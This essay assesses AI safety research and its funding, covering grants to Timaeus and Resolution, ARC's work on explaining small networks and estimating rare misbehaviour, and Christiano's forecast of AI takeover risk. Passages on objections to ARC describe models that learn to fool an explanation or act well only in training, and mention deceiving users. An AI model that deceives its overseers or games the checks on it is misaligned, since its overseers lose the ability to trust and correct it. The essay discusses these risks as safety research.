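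Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a request for proposals covering 21 areas of safety research, includes a section on estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals. The section is built around Wu and Hilton's experiments at ARC, and Open Philanthropy calls the topic one of its favourites for people with a strong theoretical background. A major funder thus offered to fund anyone who could make progress on a problem that ARC had defined.

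Open Philanthropy was more interested in activation extrapolation, which works from a model's internal numbers, than in better sampling, although sampling had done better in ARC's own tests. It reasoned that activation extrapolation might still work when a failure is too rare, or its causes too complicated, for a search to find an example. That is a sensible reason, but it concerns future models, and the evidence from existing ones favored sampling. Open Philanthropy asked for tests on events just common enough for brute-force sampling to supply the right answer, so repeated failures in those tests would presumably reduce its interest in activation extrapolation.

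It was more guarded about learning theory. It suggested investigating how deep learning differs from the idealised cases that singular learning theory and similar theories describe, and required theorists to check that real networks don't commonly violate their claims. It thought researchers should use experiments "wherever possible" to answer questions about current language models. It accepted some theory because nobody can test every input, and because people may one day have reason to distrust what their AI systems tell them. It set a high bar for wholly new plans to align superintelligence, and conceded that it might lack the expertise to recognise the useful ones.

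Open Philanthropy had become Coefficient Giving by the time it funded Resolution. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its commitments to AI safety, security and training new people were on course to pass $1 billion that year, about six times the 2024 figure. It was making decisions faster because transformative AI might be only a few years away, and making larger grants because organisations need time to grow. A typical grant now needed approval from just one person besides the investigator.

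It describes the Resolution grant as a "high conviction" bet on a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That explanation mentions neither Timaeus nor singular learning theory, so the grant is weak evidence about the quality of Timaeus's results, even though it is the largest sum anyone has given to an organisation that includes Timaeus's people. The conditional part of the money doesn't depend on research results either. Resolution hopes to attract other funders once it has shown that partly automated research works, so those funders may apply a stricter test than the first one did.

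The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which helped pay for ARC's work on random networks, ran a more conventional competition, with applicants from 466 institutions. The institute judged proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, whether anyone could act on the results, and the team's ability. Winning money this way is a better sign than getting it through a private conversation with a donor. But the judges had some prior connection to ARC, since Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, had commented on a draft of one of ARC's posts.

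Outsiders mostly have to guess why the Survival and Flourishing Fund makes its grants. Jaan Tallinn, whose money it distributes, set it up largely to have others make the decisions, so that people he met wouldn't treat him as a fundraising target. The opinions of advisers such as Mowshowitz come closest to an explanation, but they don't explain the fund's first grant to Timaeus, in 2023, because Mowshowitz advised only on the 2021, 2024 and 2025 rounds.

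### A test that Timaeus marked itself

Manifund, a charity that gives trusted individuals budgets to hand out, made the earliest grants to Timaeus. In 2023, Timaeus's founders proposed on Manifund six months of research on whether developmental interpretability was viable. This approach studies what a network has learned by following how its structure forms during training. The founders wrote that there were already reasons to believe that abrupt transitions dominate training, and that they expected to gather enough evidence to "confirm" that the programme was viable.

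In *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, an application for more funding, the founders reported that they had set out to establish viability and that "this succeeded". Their main evidence was that singular learning theory had led to new measurements such as the local learning coefficient. Those measurements were informative about small networks. But Timaeus's later experiments found stages that weren't necessarily abrupt, so the original claim about transitions held up less well than the programme it was meant to support. The applicants had set the test, judged the result and used it to support their request for further funding. This is normal in grant applications, and donors should give such self-assessments less weight because of it.

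Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calculates a return on those early grants. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. Manifund estimates that its own $143,000 would have become $7.6 million if Timaeus had been a company.

The calculation overstates the return even as an investment analogy, because an early investor's share shrinks whenever a company sells new shares. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself in each of the three following years, the return would have been about 27-fold. The larger problem is that the calculation measures success by money raised, so the return would still be 53-fold if Resolution achieved nothing. Manifund also has an interest in persuading donors to trust it with more grants of this kind. Its better argument is that the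 money came early. Hoogland says this allowed Timaeus to start research months sooner, and a small donor can make that kind of difference more easily than a large one.

### Researchers who prefer quicker results

Many interpretability researchers have stopped trying to explain networks completely. Pragmatic interpretability researchers choose a useful task, such as catching a model that is deceiving its user, and keep whatever techniques improve the results. They also find out quickly when they are wrong. If a group as talented as ARC can't explain a network with 432 weights after years of work, people who want safer models soon should probably try something else.

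*The pragmatic interpretability trap* accepts that this work can be useful but warns against mistaking usefulness for understanding. One example is activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's internal state. An oracle may give helpful answers even if nobody knows how the model being studied works, and the thoughts it reports may be made up. The essay argues that researchers should be honest about whether they are trying to understand a model or to improve a score.

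ARC measures understanding in an unusual way, by how well its methods compete with sampling. Timaeus has no comparable test for most of its measurements, and where it did compete with a leading method, it did no better. A pragmatist would be more impressed if a method derived from either theory caught a misbehaving model that simpler methods had missed.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says he understands why people choose more pragmatic work, because full explanation is extremely hard. But he thinks the safety community undervalues ARC's kind of research. Commenters on the post who disagree, or who doubt that explanations would be enough, raise several objections.

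One commenter argued that alignment isn't something researchers can find inside a model, because following an instruction literally might be helpful or negligent depending on what the person wanted and what was happening around them. The commenter accepted that explanations could give strong assurance about narrower matters, such as whether a system had looked at data it shouldn't have. Christiano answered a related question by saying that ARC is working first on precisely defined quantities. He has ideas about how to refer to things that nobody can define, such as a real diamond in a vault, but called these ideas "far from a complete story".

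Others worry about what happens when developers train against an explanation, which ARC wants to do because its ultimate aim is a better loss function. A model trained this way might learn to fool the explanation, just as it might have learned to fool a human grader. A comment on *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI* raises the same concern about estimates of rare misbehaviour. The commenter thought these estimates could help with alignment if they held up under such training, but didn't expect them to. Christiano replied to a questioner that a score for behaviour can't distinguish a good model from one that acts well only in training, but a score for how the model thinks could. ARC would also test its method by imagining an adversarial model that tries to get a low loss, but it doesn't yet have a method to test.

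The longest argument in the comments was about whether the world needs a backup plan. Christiano thinks there is a 70–80% chance that existing methods will keep working until AI is broadly superhuman, in the sense that developers could in principle use them to get competitive work out of AI without it taking over. A commenter replied that most of what companies call alignment is just more reinforcement learning, and that no technique in use has a real chance of working on superintelligence. If the commenter is right, a backup plan is more valuable than Christiano believes, but ARC's plan is no more likely to work.

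### The arithmetic of Christiano's forecast

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals. He thinks its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

To meet its goals, ARC must find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, make this work for models trained on real-world data, and use the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't, all before superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary. A 10% chance of overall success requires about a 46% chance for each of the three parts, given success in the earlier ones (0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46 ≈ 0.1). Christiano thinks finding explanations is less than 50% likely to be tractable, so his forecast implies fairly good odds for the rest.

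Let p₁ be the chance of success if ARC does its work now, p₀ the chance that someone would succeed in time without it, and r the share of takeover risk that success would remove. Ignoring smaller benefits, the proportional reduction in risk is

(p₁ − p₀) × r.

Christiano's figures make this 2%, with p₁ at 10%. He says only that success would cut the risk "by a lot" and that ARC's work now "significantly increases" the chance of it. Several combinations fit:

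| Share of risk that success removes (r) | Chance of success without ARC's work now (p₀) | What ARC's work adds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.5% | 2.5 points |
| 50% | 6% | 4 points |
| 25% | 2% | 8 points |

The forecast depends most on the 10% chance of success, which limits how much ARC's main plan can reduce the risk. Even if success removed all the risk and nobody else could have achieved it, the plan would reduce the risk only from 20% to 18%. Someone who gave ARC a 1% chance would get a reduction to 19.8% at most, and the rest of Christiano's reduction would have to come from smaller benefits. The 10% also has the least evidence behind it of any figure in the forecast, because nobody has automatically explained a large trained network before.

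The value of r depends on where the danger comes from. In the comments, Christiano says it is fairly likely that AI takes over because developers badly apply existing methods that could work in principle. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. If three quarters of the risk came from such carelessness, and ARC's methods did nothing about it, r could be no more than 25%, and ARC's work would have to supply 8 of the 10 points.

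A 2% reduction is small, but Christiano is comparing ARC with other things a few people could do. He writes that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising, some would succeed and the risk would fall greatly. If each project independently cut the remaining risk by 2%, about 34 of them would halve it. There may not be 34 projects that good, which is part of his case for supporting ARC.

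### Whether ARC would notice that it had failed

Christiano expects a "significant probability" that, if ARC fails, it will find out within 6–12 months. He wrote this in mid-2026, so the period ends around the middle of 2027. He doesn't say how large the probability is, which considerably affects what donors should infer if ARC hasn't concluded by then that it will fail. If ARC had a 50% chance of recognising a doomed programme in that time, not doing so should raise its chance of success from 10% to about 18%. With an 80% chance, it should rise to 36%.

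There is some reason to trust ARC to notice if its approach is failing. Christiano says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does. His reply to Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* also means that ARC can no longer blame a failure on brute facts about the computation.

He told a commenter, "We can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks", and said that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". He was speaking of ARC's standard of exhaustive understanding, which the handmade analysis of a network with ten weights comes close to meeting. He also doubts that any other approach to interpretability can handle the AlgZoo models. Earlier, in 2025, someone who had first interned at ARC in 2022 wrote that its conceptual and theoretical progress was the fastest they had seen. Both accounts can be true, because ARC had found a much clearer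 problem and still couldn't solve it for small trained networks.

Another commenter claimed to have already solved the 432-weight network using a private tool. According to a summary written by Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models, the network's accuracy is 0.953019, which exactly matches the sampled figure. This match is suspicious because two independent estimates would normally agree to six decimal places only if the sample had something like 180 billion runs. It suggests that the tool sorted the sampled errors into categories and added them up again, which would always give the right total. Outsiders can't check this because the code isn't public. But ARC's noisy copies of the model offer a fair test, and an estimate that matched sampling across them would be hard to dismiss.

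In the same post, Christiano described ARC's "bold conjecture" that mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method on every problem. The counterexample from OpenAI's model has since refuted one precise version of the conjecture, but ARC's plan needs only the weaker matching sampling principle. Donors should therefore ask in advance which result would count against the plan itself. Continued failure on networks with a few hundred weights, after a year of much heavier use of AI in the research, would be a strong candidate.
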